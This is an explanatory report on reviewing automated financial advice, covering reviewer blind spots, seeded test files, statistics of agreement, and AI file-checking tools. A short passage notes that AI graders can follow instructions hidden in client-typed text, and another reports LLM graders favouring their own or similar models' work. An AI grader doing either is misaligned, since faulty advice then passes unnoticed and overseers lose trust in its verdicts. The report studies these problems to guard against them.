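File reviewers should do better than crowd workers, because they are experts doing their own job and their task is to look for faults. But the radiologists were experts too, and a reviewer who opens the Statement of Advice first is in much the same position, since they see the machine's answer before forming their own. The Statement also gives reasons for its answer, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A fluent paragraph on why a portfolio suits the client is hard to check, whereas a log that shows which answers triggered which rules is easier.

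### Missing what is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images, roughly as a baggage screener looks for knives. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experimenters found the same effect with luggage images, mammograms and road hazards, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

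A second experiment by Wolfe and colleagues is more relevant to file review. Half the images contained a target, but some targets appeared far more often than others. People missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the rarest. So a reviewer who regularly finds late documents could still be poor at noticing an unusual tax error. The gap was even wider in data from a game called Airport Scanner, where players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

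Professionals have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to the trade report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Six radiologists later read only these 100 cases, half of which had cancer, and missed a much smaller share. The researchers add in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that they chose these cases specially, so the 30% doesn't measure the hospital's overall performance.

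Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets. They separated sensitivity, which is people's ability to tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is the amount of evidence people want before they report a target. When targets became rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity hardly changed. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

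If the same happens in file review, a reviewer may see an odd figure and decide it is probably fine. More training in tax law wouldn't fix that. Attention matters too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

How far this applies depends on the fault. A wrong digit, or an answer on page nine that contradicts one on page two, is quite like a knife in a bag, because a reviewer who looked at it properly would recognise it at once. In the advice to the tenant with the card debt, every fact is in plain view, but the reviewer has to work out that together they make the advice bad. We can learn less about that kind of reasoning from image searches. The rarity of the targets is comparable, though. Most of the conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets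 in 2% to 5% of images, and an advice firm with 5% unsuitable files would be at the top of that range.

### Standards that shift as the files improve

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for half of the participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The shift persisted when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would become rarer, or even paid them to be consistent.

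One of their later studies is the closest of these experiments to file review. Eighty-four students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. At first a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, but for half the students that share fell in steps to about 4%. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give participants a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. The proposals averaged 25 words and the reviewers were students, so a trained adviser with a full file and written criteria might judge more consistently.

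Suppose the example firm fixes its worst rules, but the share of files that its reviewer fails stays at 5% for two years. The repairs may have done nothing, or the advice may have improved while the reviewer began failing borderline files that would have passed before. The firm can't tell which from the failure rate alone. It could keep 20 borderline files from the first year, change the names and dates, and mix them in with the files for review a year later. If the reviewer failed six of them the first time and 12 the second, the reviewer has probably become stricter.

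Rare faults therefore seem to make people too lenient in some tasks and too strict in others, and feedback explains part of the difference. According to Caruso and colleagues, people who classify items without learning whether they were right tend to widen their idea of what counts as a target, while people who get feedback after each item become more reluctant to report one. In searches through images, withholding feedback reduces leniency but doesn't reliably make people too strict. File reviewers seldom find out whether they were right. A reasonable guess is that they overlook rare, specific errors and also grow stricter on borderline judgements, so a firm should test for both.

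### What agreement between reviewers shows

The cheapest test is to have two people grade the same files without seeing each other's grades. The share of files on which they agree is a misleading measure when most files pass.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 files. Both pass 90, both fail two, and they split on the other eight, with each reviewer failing four that the other passed. They agree on 92% of the files. But each reviewer passes 94 files and fails six, and two people who did that at random would both pass a file with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 and both fail it with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, so they would agree about 88.7% of the time.

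Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the ten files that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only two. Whether a borderline file passed would depend heavily on which reviewer checked it.

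Kappa depends on how common failures are, so a firm shouldn't compare its kappa with one from a set of files with many more failures. If the same two reviewers had each failed half the files and still agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84. Kappa is also imprecise when there are few failures. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.65, so the firm can't be sure that its reviewers agree more often than chance would predict. A better test set would include more doubtful files, perhaps 50 that an earlier reviewer or an automated check had questioned and 50 ordinary ones.

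High agreement doesn't mean the reviewers are right, either. Two reviewers who don't know about a new tax limit will both miss the error in every file that uses the old one. To measure accuracy, the firm needs files where it already knows the correct answer.

### Seeded files

A seeded file is one with a planted fault. Airports have tested their screeners in a similar way for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, required in many countries, that projects pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns straight away that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls below the standard has to retrain.

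An advice firm can make a seed, or test file with a planted error, by changing one thing in a file that has no faults, such as raising the client's card debt without changing the recommendation. A second expert should confirm that the altered file is faulty, since otherwise the firm may mark a reviewer down for correctly passing it. If reviewers sometimes ring clients, whoever runs the test needs to intercept the call and have answers ready. Reviewers should know that seeds exist, but not which files they are. The firm must also remove the seeds before it calculates its real fault rate.

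If reviewers find 18 of 30 seeded faults, the estimated recognition rate is 60%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 41% to 77%, so the test shows that reviewers miss many faults but is too small to establish whether they miss a quarter or more than half. If they found 72 of 120 seeded faults, the interval would narrow to about 51% to 69%.

The firm needs to plant some sound files too. Someone who fails everything would find all 30 faults. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly fails three of 30 sound files, a false alarm rate of 10%. At a firm where 10 of 200 files are faulty, this reviewer would correctly fail six and wrongly fail 19 of the other 190, and so report a fault rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 5%. The firm can correct for this:

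true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (recognition rate − false alarm rate)

That gives (0.125 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 5%. This result depends on the recognition rate, which is uncertain. At a rate of 41% the result would be about 8%, and at 77% it would be under 4%. In practice, it is better for a second person to read the 25 failed files, which takes about 13 hours and will remove many of the false alarms.

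### Why the seeds must cover several kinds of fault

The 18 faults that the reviewers found might break down like this:

| Seeded fault | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 6 | 6 |
| An outdated legal limit | 6 | 5 |
| Advice that ignores one of the client's answers | 6 | 5 |
| A question the tool should have asked | 6 | 1 |
| An unrealistic assumption about growth | 6 | 1 |

Reviewers found 16 of the 18 faults in the first three rows but only two of the 12 in the last two, so the 60% average does not describe any of the rows. The average also depends on which faults the firm chose to plant. If the firm had planted only arithmetic errors, it could have reported a perfect score.

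Six seeds of each kind are enough to expose a large gap, but too few to estimate the detection rate for each kind. Finding one in six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The six also have to differ. If they all leave out the same question, a reviewer who has never thought of that question will miss all of them, and the firm has in effect run only one test.

The faults in the last two rows are hard to plant among real files because the seeds stand out. If every real file assumes growth of 7% and the seed assumes 10%, reviewers will catch the seed more often than a real fault that is the same in every file. A file that lacks the usual question about debts also stands out. To test for these faults, the firm should write a separate batch of perhaps ten files from an imaginary tool, give them all the same flaw, and ask the reviewer what is wrong with the tool. Each batch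 gives only one result per reviewer, so the firm would have to repeat the test with different flaws.

Seeding can also affect how well reviewers detect errors. Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare letter T among Ls, mixed in extra images that contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the real Ts. In a second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When all the extra images contained one of the letters, detection of that letter improved the most, but detection of the other didn't improve at all. Planting arithmetic errors may therefore make reviewers better at finding arithmetic errors but no better at finding other kinds.

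This improvement is welcome, but it makes the test less representative of normal reviewing, because planting faults makes them more common than usual. If the example firm put 30 seeds into its 200 files a year, about one file in eight would be a seed. Evans and colleagues avoided the problem by adding cases so slowly that cancer didn't become noticeably more common in the radiologists' work. To keep seeds to 5% of the pile, the firm could plant only about ten a year, so reaching 30 would take three years. A small firm has to choose between a quick test that probably overstates how well its reviewers find errors and a slow one that is more realistic. A sensible approach would be to run a quick test at the start, to look for blind spots, and then plant a few seeds every month.

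### Second readers, outside firms and calibration meetings

Seeds cover only the faults that somebody thought of, but a blind second review can pick up others. A second person grades a random selection of the files that the first reviewer has read, without seeing the first reviewer's grades or notes. Seeing them would influence the second reviewer's judgement, as the machine's output influenced the radiologists'. The selection must include files that the first reviewer passed, because rechecking only the failed files can reveal false alarms but not misses.

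Two blind readings also allow an estimate of how many faulty files both reviewers missed. In the kappa example, each reviewer failed six files, including two that both failed. Suppose a third person confirms that all ten failed files are faulty. The second reviewer caught two of the first reviewer's six, which suggests a recognition rate of about a third. The second reviewer's own six would then be about a third of all the faulty files, so there would be about 18, of which both reviewers missed eight. This estimate is very rough because the overlap is only two files. It also assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. If they share blind spots, the true number is higher.

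An outside firm is less likely to share the in-house reviewers' blind spots. The BareRock commentator in Financial Reporter, who has run large teams of file checkers, sent samples to several consultancies for blind checking and compared their findings with the team's own. In the commentator's experience, even good in-house reviewers become less objective because they sit beside the advisers, know the clients, and stop questioning how the firm has always worked. Similarly, a reviewer who works closely with an automated tool's programmers may come to accept their explanation of why it doesn't ask about debt. Consultancies can also share blind spots with one another, especially if they all work from the same regulator's template.

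In a calibration meeting, reviewers each grade the same few files alone, hand in their grades, and then discuss the files they disagree on. They hand in the grades first because people who haven't committed to a view may follow the most senior person in the room. The group then writes down what it decided, for example that money a client needs within three years shouldn't go into share funds. To check whether the meeting helped, the firm should measure agreement on new files, because everybody now knows the answers to the old ones. It should also include a file or two with a known fault, or the reviewers may learn to make the same mistakes.

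The table gives rough estimates of the hours needed at the invented firm, which already spends 100 hours a year on its 200 files. The estimates are based on an assumed two hours to build each seed.

| Method | Example | Extra hours a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded files | 10 seeds | 25 | Only faults that somebody thought of |
| Blind second review | 40 files | 20 | Reviewers may share blind spots |
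| Outside re-review | 20 files | 10, plus fees | A small sample contains few faults |
| Calibration meetings | 3 reviewers, 10 files, one two-hour meeting | 21 | Agreement may rise without accuracy |

Using all four would raise the cost of review by about three-quarters. A firm that can afford only one should probably choose blind second review, since it needs no preparation and also checks the grades given to real clients' files.

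### Remedies and their costs

The easiest way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers form a view before they read the software's advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely on a machine's recommendation less when they have to decide before seeing it. Some over-reliance remains, since the participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* also answered first and still showed it. Writing down a view in two or three sentences takes perhaps five minutes a file, or about 17 hours a year for 200 files. A review form that hides the recommendation until the reviewer has saved their own view would make the step hard to skip.

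Instructions and responsibility help too. According to *Check the box!*, people in flight simulators showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or accuracy. People who were told about the bias and encouraged to verify the system also did better than a control group. A firm can apply both findings at almost no cost by explaining automation bias to its reviewers and putting their names on their grades.

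The case for limiting workload rests on findings about mental load. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military that found people skip independent checks more often under heavy load. A firm can't tell from this how many files a day are too many, and ten seeds a year are far too few to compare mornings with afternoons. Eight files, or four hours of reading, seems a cautious daily limit. A minimum time per file is less promising, because Becker and colleagues list forced delays among the measures that failed to eliminate the problem with rare targets.

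Rotating reviewers brings in people with different gaps in their knowledge and makes it less likely that one person's drifting standard will go unnoticed. But a new reviewer has to learn how the tool works, and may miss things the previous one knew to look for. Changing one reviewer in three each year would preserve most of that knowledge.

The evidence on using two reviewers is mixed. In one of the flight simulator studies in *Check the box!*, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. In searches for rare targets, some experiments found that a second searcher helped and others found that it didn't. It is probably safer to have the two work separately than together. Even then, having both read every file isn't the best use of their time if the aim is to find a systematic error. Suppose the firm can pay for 400 readings, a fault affects 0.5% of cases, and each reviewer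 has a recognition rate of 0.6, independent of the other's:

| Use of 400 readings | Chance of detection if misses are lapses | Chance of detection if misses are blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers read the same 200 files | 57% | 53% |
| Each reviewer reads a different 200 files | 70% | 62% |

Having two people read different files gives better results in both columns, because the sample is twice as large and both people still contribute their knowledge. Reading a file twice makes more sense when the grade of that particular file matters, for example because it decides whether a client gets compensation, and for the small share of files that the firm uses to measure its reviewers.

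To help reviewers find rare faults, the firm could also give them a short practice batch before the real files, in which half the files are faulty, and tell them the answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve searches for rare targets, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem in an airport queue or a cancer clinic than in file review, where one usually takes up half an hour of a colleague's time. That is worthwhile if the practice batch helps the reviewer notice one more client with the wrong advice.

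## Combining AI file checks with human review

The invented firm's reviewers read 200 of its 20,000 files a year. Software could read all 20,000, and several UK companies now sell AI file checks, which read advice files and flag possible faults. People in the industry disagree about how far a firm can rely on these checks, and especially about whether a person still needs to read a file that the AI passes.

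### How an AI file check works

The software first extracts facts such as the client's debts, goals and recommended product. This is a big job with a human adviser's files, where a debt might appear only in the meeting notes. A robo-adviser already stores most answers in separate fields, so the software mainly has to extract facts from clients' free-text answers and a language model's replies.

It then compares the facts with fixed rules. One rule might flag any client who needs the money within three years but has more than 20% of it in shares. That rule would flag the tenant from the worked file, who needed $5,000 in 12 months and had a portfolio that was 60% shares. Fixed rules are cheap and consistent, but they miss any problem that nobody has written a rule for.

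Next, a language model checks the file against a rubric, a set of written criteria such as "Do the reasons deal with every debt the client reported?" *AI compliance in advice networks*, by the vendor Aveni, describes ready-made questions based on the FCA's Consumer Duty. The criteria need to be specific to finance. *FinGuard* (2026), which derived its violation categories from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, points out that general safety filters miss most financial violations because these depend on specific provisions.

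Finally, the software combines the results and decides whether to flag the file for a person. Adding up marks is risky because a high mark for a clear explanation could offset a serious breach. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a simulated test of AI investment advisers, avoids this by making its scores conditional on compliance. The firm also has to set the threshold for flagging a file. A lower threshold catches more faulty files, but reviewers then have to read more sound ones.

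### What vendors claim

In June 2026, Fintel, which owns the compliance consultancies Simplybiz and threesixty, announced that all their advice-firm customers would get AI checks on every advice case from August. IFA Magazine's *AI file checking service delivered to all Simplybiz and threesixty customers* reports Fintel's claim that its compliance experts "rigorously trained" the software to assess advice quality and pick out files for human attention. Two trade reports, Briah's *Simplybiz introduces AI file checking service* and Financial Planning Today's *Fintel to use AI to check client files*, say the technology will support over 3,300 firms, but Fintel's announcement uses that number for its existing compliance business.

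*Simplybiz and threesixty advisers to get access to Fintel's AI file checker* (Loddington, 2026) says that human checks are "built in as standard", but adds that they happen where a file needs further review. If people only read the files that the AI flags, Fintel can't know how many faults the AI misses. Fintel may well sample the other files too, but the announcement doesn't mention it. Nor does it give any accuracy figures, such as the share of faulty files the AI finds or the share of sound files it flags by mistake. Alex Whitson, who runs Fintel Services, says that AI checking alone is "not sufficient for robust suitability assessments". That is a surprisingly modest claim for a vendor, although Fintel also sells the human checks.

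When Aveni launched its File Check tool in November 2026, it said early users had cut review times by up to 78% (Professional Adviser, *Aveni launches AI tool to speed up advice compliance reviews*, 2026). At the invented firm, a 78% cut would shorten a half-hour review to under seven minutes. Reviewers could save a lot of time by not having to search documents for facts. But they need about five minutes just to write down what advice would fit the client, so a seven-minute review probably leaves out some of the thinking.

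Another vendor's announcement, FF News' *Attivo Deploys Recordsure's AI Technology to Evidence Its Ongoing Advice Compliance*, says the advice firm Attivo uses AI to flag cases and can then spend "100% of its skilled people's time" on the high-risk ones. Taken literally, this means no skilled person reads the other cases.

The FCA expects firms that buy AI file-checking tools to vet the supplier and oversee its use of AI, as Regulation Tomorrow explains. Without published accuracy figures, a firm has to measure the tool's accuracy on its own files.

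### Should AI judge the advice?

The BareRock commentator in Financial Reporter thinks AI should read every file for completeness and structure, while people judge the advice in a sample chosen for risk. This is a view from the insurance side, as BareRock pays when advice goes wrong and already offers better terms to firms with regular independent reviews. The commentator praises AI because it catches errors such as a wrong client name or an unfilled template field, and doesn't get bored. But AI checks files against the rules it has been given without testing whether those rules are right. BareRock often runs the same work through AI more than once, and the results rarely match.

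Other companies want AI to judge the advice as well. According to Financial Reporter's *AI file checker set to launch*, BAT Software planned a tool that would first check files for completeness and later grade them as suitable or unsuitable, with a written opinion. The announcement contains no evidence of how accurate those grades would be.

BareRock's division of labour makes sense for human advisers, whose files are often incomplete. It leaves AI with very little to do in automated advice, where the software asks every question and produces every document. The tenant's file was complete, as nearly all the others are. A completeness check might find a storage failure, but not bad advice. AI checks are therefore only very useful to a robo-adviser if language models can judge the substance of advice reasonably well.

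### How often language models agree with experts

Several papers in related fields have compared a language model's grades with those of human experts. *EADC* (2026) did this for compliance, *LexRubric* (2026) for open-ended legal tasks, and *AppellateGen* (2026) for appeal judgments. *Fund2Persona* (2026) asked people and language models to choose the better of two pieces of personalised financial advice, and *FrontierFinance* (2026) asked both to grade the kind of spreadsheet financial models that analysts build.

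| Test | Human graders | Agreement between model and humans |
|---|---|---|
| *EADC* | A legal expert, 36 responses | Weighted kappa 0.79 |
| *LexRubric* | Three legal experts, 50 tasks | 79%, kappa 0.59 |
| *Fund2Persona* | 15 people, 10 choices each | 79%, where chance is 50% |
| *AppellateGen* | Four legal experts, 50 cases | Kappa 0.45 on the predicted outcome |
| *FrontierFinance* | Finance experts | Correlation 0.62 with a rubric, 0.20 without |

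(Weighted kappa penalises a large disagreement more than a small one. Only five of the 15 people in *Fund2Persona* worked in finance.)

These results are better than they may look, because experts also disagree with each other. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) cites a study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was only 0.58, where 1 is perfect. The measures differ too much to rank models against experts, but a good language model might agree with an expert about as often as a second expert would.

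Nagl also finds that a rubric written for the particular task improves a model's agreement with human graders more than anything else does. The jump from 0.20 to 0.62 in *FrontierFinance* fits this finding. So a firm should write separate criteria for each type of advice, such as debt or retirement advice, rather than just ask a model whether the advice is suitable.

Firms should also check whose agreement a figure measures. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a test of financial language models, cites kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 to support its use of AI graders. But these measure how far three finance professionals agreed with each other when they reviewed the AI's work, so the kappas could be high even if all three thought the AI was wrong.

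None of these tests used complete advice files, where a grader has to notice what is missing as well as judge what is there. Nagl found no study that tested whether AI graders accept a defensible answer that differs from the model answer. This gap is serious for advice because several different portfolios may suit the same client. A checker that compares every file with one ideal portfolio could reject a lot of sound advice.

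According to Nagl, AI graders also tend to favour long answers and can follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. In an advice file, that text includes whatever the client typed. Asking the AI to quote a passage in support of each verdict helps the reviewer check it, but an accurate quotation doesn't prove that the verdict is right. For example, the tenant did tick a box accepting that the tool doesn't advise on debt, and an AI could quote that accurately while wrongly passing the file.

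Nagl concludes that where a student's credit is at stake, AI should assist an examiner who reads every answer. The invented firm can't afford to have someone read every file, so it would rely on the AI more than Nagl recommends. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) similarly argues that AI graders in finance should be treated as structured evaluators, not sources of truth. It recommends fixed model versions, documented instructions and comparison with human-rated examples. When graders disagree strongly, an expert should look at the case, because averaging the scores would hide the problem. An advice firm could apply this by running the check on each file three times and flagging any where the verdicts differ.

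### When the checker makes the adviser's mistakes

If a language model gives the advice, a second model that checks it may score it too highly. In *FrontierFinance*, the AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, consistently scored AI-built work higher than human experts did, even with a detailed rubric. The paper excluded Sonnet's own work from its analysis because there were signs that the grader favoured it.

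*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which leading models recognised their own writing and preferred it. Models that recognised it more reliably also preferred it more strongly. But the bias varies in size and even in direction. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other models' ratings of the same answers, and on one set of questions the difference ranged from −38% to +90%. A firm therefore has to measure the bias in the model it uses.

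Buying the checker from a different company probably helps, but less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models in general. Shared errors distort grading because a grader that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. In the study, graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

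Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If two graders are each wrong on 8 files in 100, independent errors would coincide on fewer than one file in 100. At 7.7 times that rate, they would coincide on about five, so the second grader would miss most of the first grader's errors.

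A panel of AI graders is therefore worth less than its size suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent graders a panel is equivalent to, where n is the number of graders and ρ the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation for these three was 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent graders. Adding weaker models, which made different mistakes, made the panel more independent, but its majority vote on that dataset was slightly less accurate than that of the original three (91.5% against 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure each grader's accuracy and find the mistakes that graders share. For an advice firm, those examples would be files that experts have carefully graded.

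Some firms might use a cheap classifier to screen the files and send only the uncertain ones to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this approach with two classifiers on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. It saved a lot of money because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers. But when the classifiers were confidently wrong, the language models made the same error more than 85% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. Even with ideal settings, the two-stage system beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points.

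None of these experiments used advice files either, but a shared error could let a faulty file pass. Ross and Lo found that most of the models they tested based their portfolios largely on the client's stated risk tolerance. A checker that did the same would match the tenant's "balanced" risk label to the balanced portfolio and pass the file.

Another result from the same study suggests that a good explanation can sway AI graders. Ross and Lo had GPT-5.4 Nano recommend portfolios with and without searching the web, and used two models from other companies to compare the explanations. The graders rated the explanations written with web search as more relevant to the client's profile in 87% of comparisons. Yet the portfolios themselves were more alike from client to client with web search. The graders weren't wrong about the explanations, which were all they saw, but an AI file check that relies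 heavily on the explanation could wrongly conclude that the advice is tailored to the client.

A language model probably shares fewer errors with a tool that follows fixed rules, because the two work differently. The firm can easily lose this advantage by using the tool's design documents as the checker's criteria. If those documents don't mention card debt, the checker won't flag it either. Someone who didn't design the tool should write the criteria.

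### Why people must also read unflagged files

Suppose the invented firm's AI check flags 1,000 of the year's 20,000 files. Reviewers read 100 random files from the flagged group and find 40 faulty. They also read 200 random files from the other 19,000 and find two faulty. As with any stratified sample, the firm estimates the number of faulty files in each group and adds the two estimates.

| Group | Cases | Files read | Faulty files found | Estimated faulty cases | 95% interval |
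|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 400 | 300–500 |
| Unflagged | 19,000 | 200 | 2 | 190 | 20–680 |
| Total | 20,000 | 300 | 42 | 590 | |

The AI flagged about 400 of an estimated 590 faulty files, or 68%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where each faulty file found represents 95 files. The AI would have caught about 95% of faulty files if only 20 unflagged files were faulty, but only 37% if 680 were.

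If reviewers had read only flagged files, the firm would know about the 400 faulty cases but have no estimate of the other 190 in the unflagged files. It also couldn't tell if the AI got worse. If a supplier's update made the model miss more faults, the number of flags would fall and the advice would appear to have improved.

A single accuracy figure would hide all this. In the example, the AI correctly classifies 400 faulty files and 18,810 sound ones, so it is 96% accurate. A program that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate, because 97% of the files are sound. A firm should ask the vendor what share of faulty files the AI catches and what share of sound files it flags by mistake, which here are 68% and about 3%.

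In this example, the AI's assessment of substance is valuable for choosing which files to review, even though it isn't reliable enough to clear them. Reviewers would find 42 faulty files with its help, but only about nine in 300 files drawn at random from the whole book. The estimate of the total number of faulty files is also more precise, and a simple random sample would need about 560 files to match it.

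Reading more unflagged files narrows the range slowly. If the firm read 1,000 and found 10 faulty, the range would still run from about 90 to 350 cases, and the extra 800 files would take 400 hours. Combining results from several years requires less extra reading, and works as long as neither the advice tool nor the checker has changed much. The firm can also run hundreds of seeded files through the AI at little cost to find out which kinds of planted fault it misses, but it still needs the sample of real files.

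The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. If they miss the same share in flagged and unflagged files, the total is too low but the 68% is still right. However, reviewers know where to look in a flagged file, so they may miss fewer faults there. Suppose they recognise 90% of the faults in flagged files and only 60% in unflagged ones. The corrected estimates are about 444 faulty cases among the flagged files and 317 among the unflagged ones, which means the AI caught only 58%.

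The firm can reduce this problem by mixing the 300 files together and hiding the flags. About one file in seven is then faulty, compared with one in a hundred if the unflagged files are reviewed separately, and people often miss faults that rare.

### Hiding the AI's verdict from the reviewer

Nagl reports that human graders drift towards a grade they have already seen. A reviewer who starts with the AI's verdict may therefore not reach an independent view, which is a form of automation bias. The reviewer is more likely to pass a file quickly if the AI found no fault, and to look for something to justify a verdict of "unsuitable". Nagl adds that nobody has yet tested how well examiners correct an AI grader that is confidently wrong.

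The reviewer should grade the file and save the grade before seeing the AI's verdict. If they change their mind afterwards, the form should record both grades and the reason for the change. The AI can safely show some things earlier, such as a list of the client's debts with links to the original answers. Even then, the reviewer needs access to the whole file in case the AI left something out.

The firm can run an experiment to find out whether the AI's verdicts anchor its own reviewers. It uses files that the AI graded wrongly and whose correct grade experts have already settled. For each file, it randomly decides whether a reviewer sees the AI's verdict before or after grading. Files that the AI wrongly flagged are easy to find, since 60 of the 100 flagged files in the example were sound. Files that it wrongly passed are rare, so the firm will have to plant faults in sound files and keep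 those that the AI still passes. No reviewer should get a file they have read before.

Suppose reviewers grade 75% of these files correctly when the verdict is hidden and 50% when they see it first. With 40 files in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 45 percentage points, which is enough to show that the verdict influences them. With 20 in each group, the interval would include zero. The larger test takes about 40 hours of reading.

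The experiment should include some files where the AI is right, because seeing the verdict may help reviewers there, but the firm shouldn't judge the result by overall accuracy. If seeing a correct verdict raised reviewers' accuracy from 75% to 90% and seeing a wrong one lowered it to 50%, they would do much better on unflagged files overall, because the AI is right on 99 of every 100. But they would catch only half of the faults the AI had missed, instead of three-quarters, and the purpose of reading unflagged files is to find those faults.

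## What to do when a review finds a fault

When a review finds a fault in automated advice, the firm should first identify the other clients whose advice relied on the same rule, data or model version. If software that follows fixed rules gave one client the wrong portfolio, it gave the same portfolio to everyone who entered the same answers while that version was running. A language model's answers can vary, but a fault that appears in 5% of runs will still reach about one in 20 similar clients. A human adviser's mistake may be a one-off, so there the natural next step is to read more of that adviser's files.

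ASIC expects a firm that detects an error in an algorithm to fix it immediately if the error is likely to cause client loss or a breach of the law, and to give no advice until it has done so (paragraph 255.113 of its guide). The firm should also have procedures for identifying and contacting clients who received inappropriate advice (255.114).

According to 255.115, suspending the algorithm is unlikely to be enough. The firm may also have to notify ASIC within 30 calendar days of first knowing that there are reasonable grounds to believe a "reportable situation" has arisen. A reportable situation is usually a significant breach of the firm's main legal duties. Under 255.116, ASIC also expects the firm to review other advice that may have been defective and to compensate clients who lost money.

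### Preserving the evidence and reproducing the fault

In the worked file, the tool advised a tenant who owed $6,000 on a credit card to put all $8,000 of her savings into funds. Before anyone changes the software, the reviewer should save her file, the version of the tool she used and the logs from the day it advised her. Programmers tend to want to fix a fault as soon as they hear about it, and a quick fix can overwrite the evidence.

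Someone then reruns her case on the saved version. At the invented firm, the tool returns the same portfolio whether her card debt is $6,000 or nothing. According to the design documents, it should turn away anyone whose card debt is more than half their savings, so the filter isn't working. A programmer moved the debt question to a new screen a year ago, and the filter has been reading the old, empty field ever since.

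(The tool also ignored the date of her move. That fault needs its own investigation, and the client numbers below cover only the debt.)

### Suspending too early or too late

The firm now has a confirmed error that is likely to cause loss, so 255.113 applies. It is unclear from that paragraph whether the firm has to stop all its advice or only the advice that the fault can affect. The safest reading is that it has to stop all of it. But this fault can't harm a client without card debt, so blocking only the clients who report card debt seems defensible. A firm that doesn't know which clients a fault can affect should shut down the whole tool.

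Deciding whether to block advice is harder when a reviewer only suspects a fault. Suppose that making a client wait costs the client and the firm a total of $50, and that the faulty advice costs an affected client $400 on average. Blocking is then worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real is above 50/400, or one in eight. This threshold is the same whether the fault affects two clients a week or all 80 a day, as long as the firm can limit the block to the clients at risk.

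If the firm can't block only the affected clients, it can stop the bad advice only by shutting down the whole tool. That costs $4,000 a day, while the filter fault does about $160 of damage a day. A firm should therefore build the means to block a chosen group of clients before it needs them. But once the firm has confirmed the fault, the higher cost of a shutdown doesn't justify carrying on, because the firm would be knowingly giving two clients a week bad advice.

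Some consequences are harder to quantify. ASIC warns that an insurer may treat the losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim, so a policy limit that looks generous for one client could run out quickly when hundreds are affected. But if every false alarm closes the business for a day, reviewers may become reluctant to report suspected faults.

Written triggers help because nobody then has to weigh lost revenue against client harm in the middle of an incident. ASIC expects firms to have controls for suspending advice but sets no thresholds. The FCA expects escalation triggers and fallback options for AI systems, according to The Paypers (2026). These triggers would suit the invented firm:

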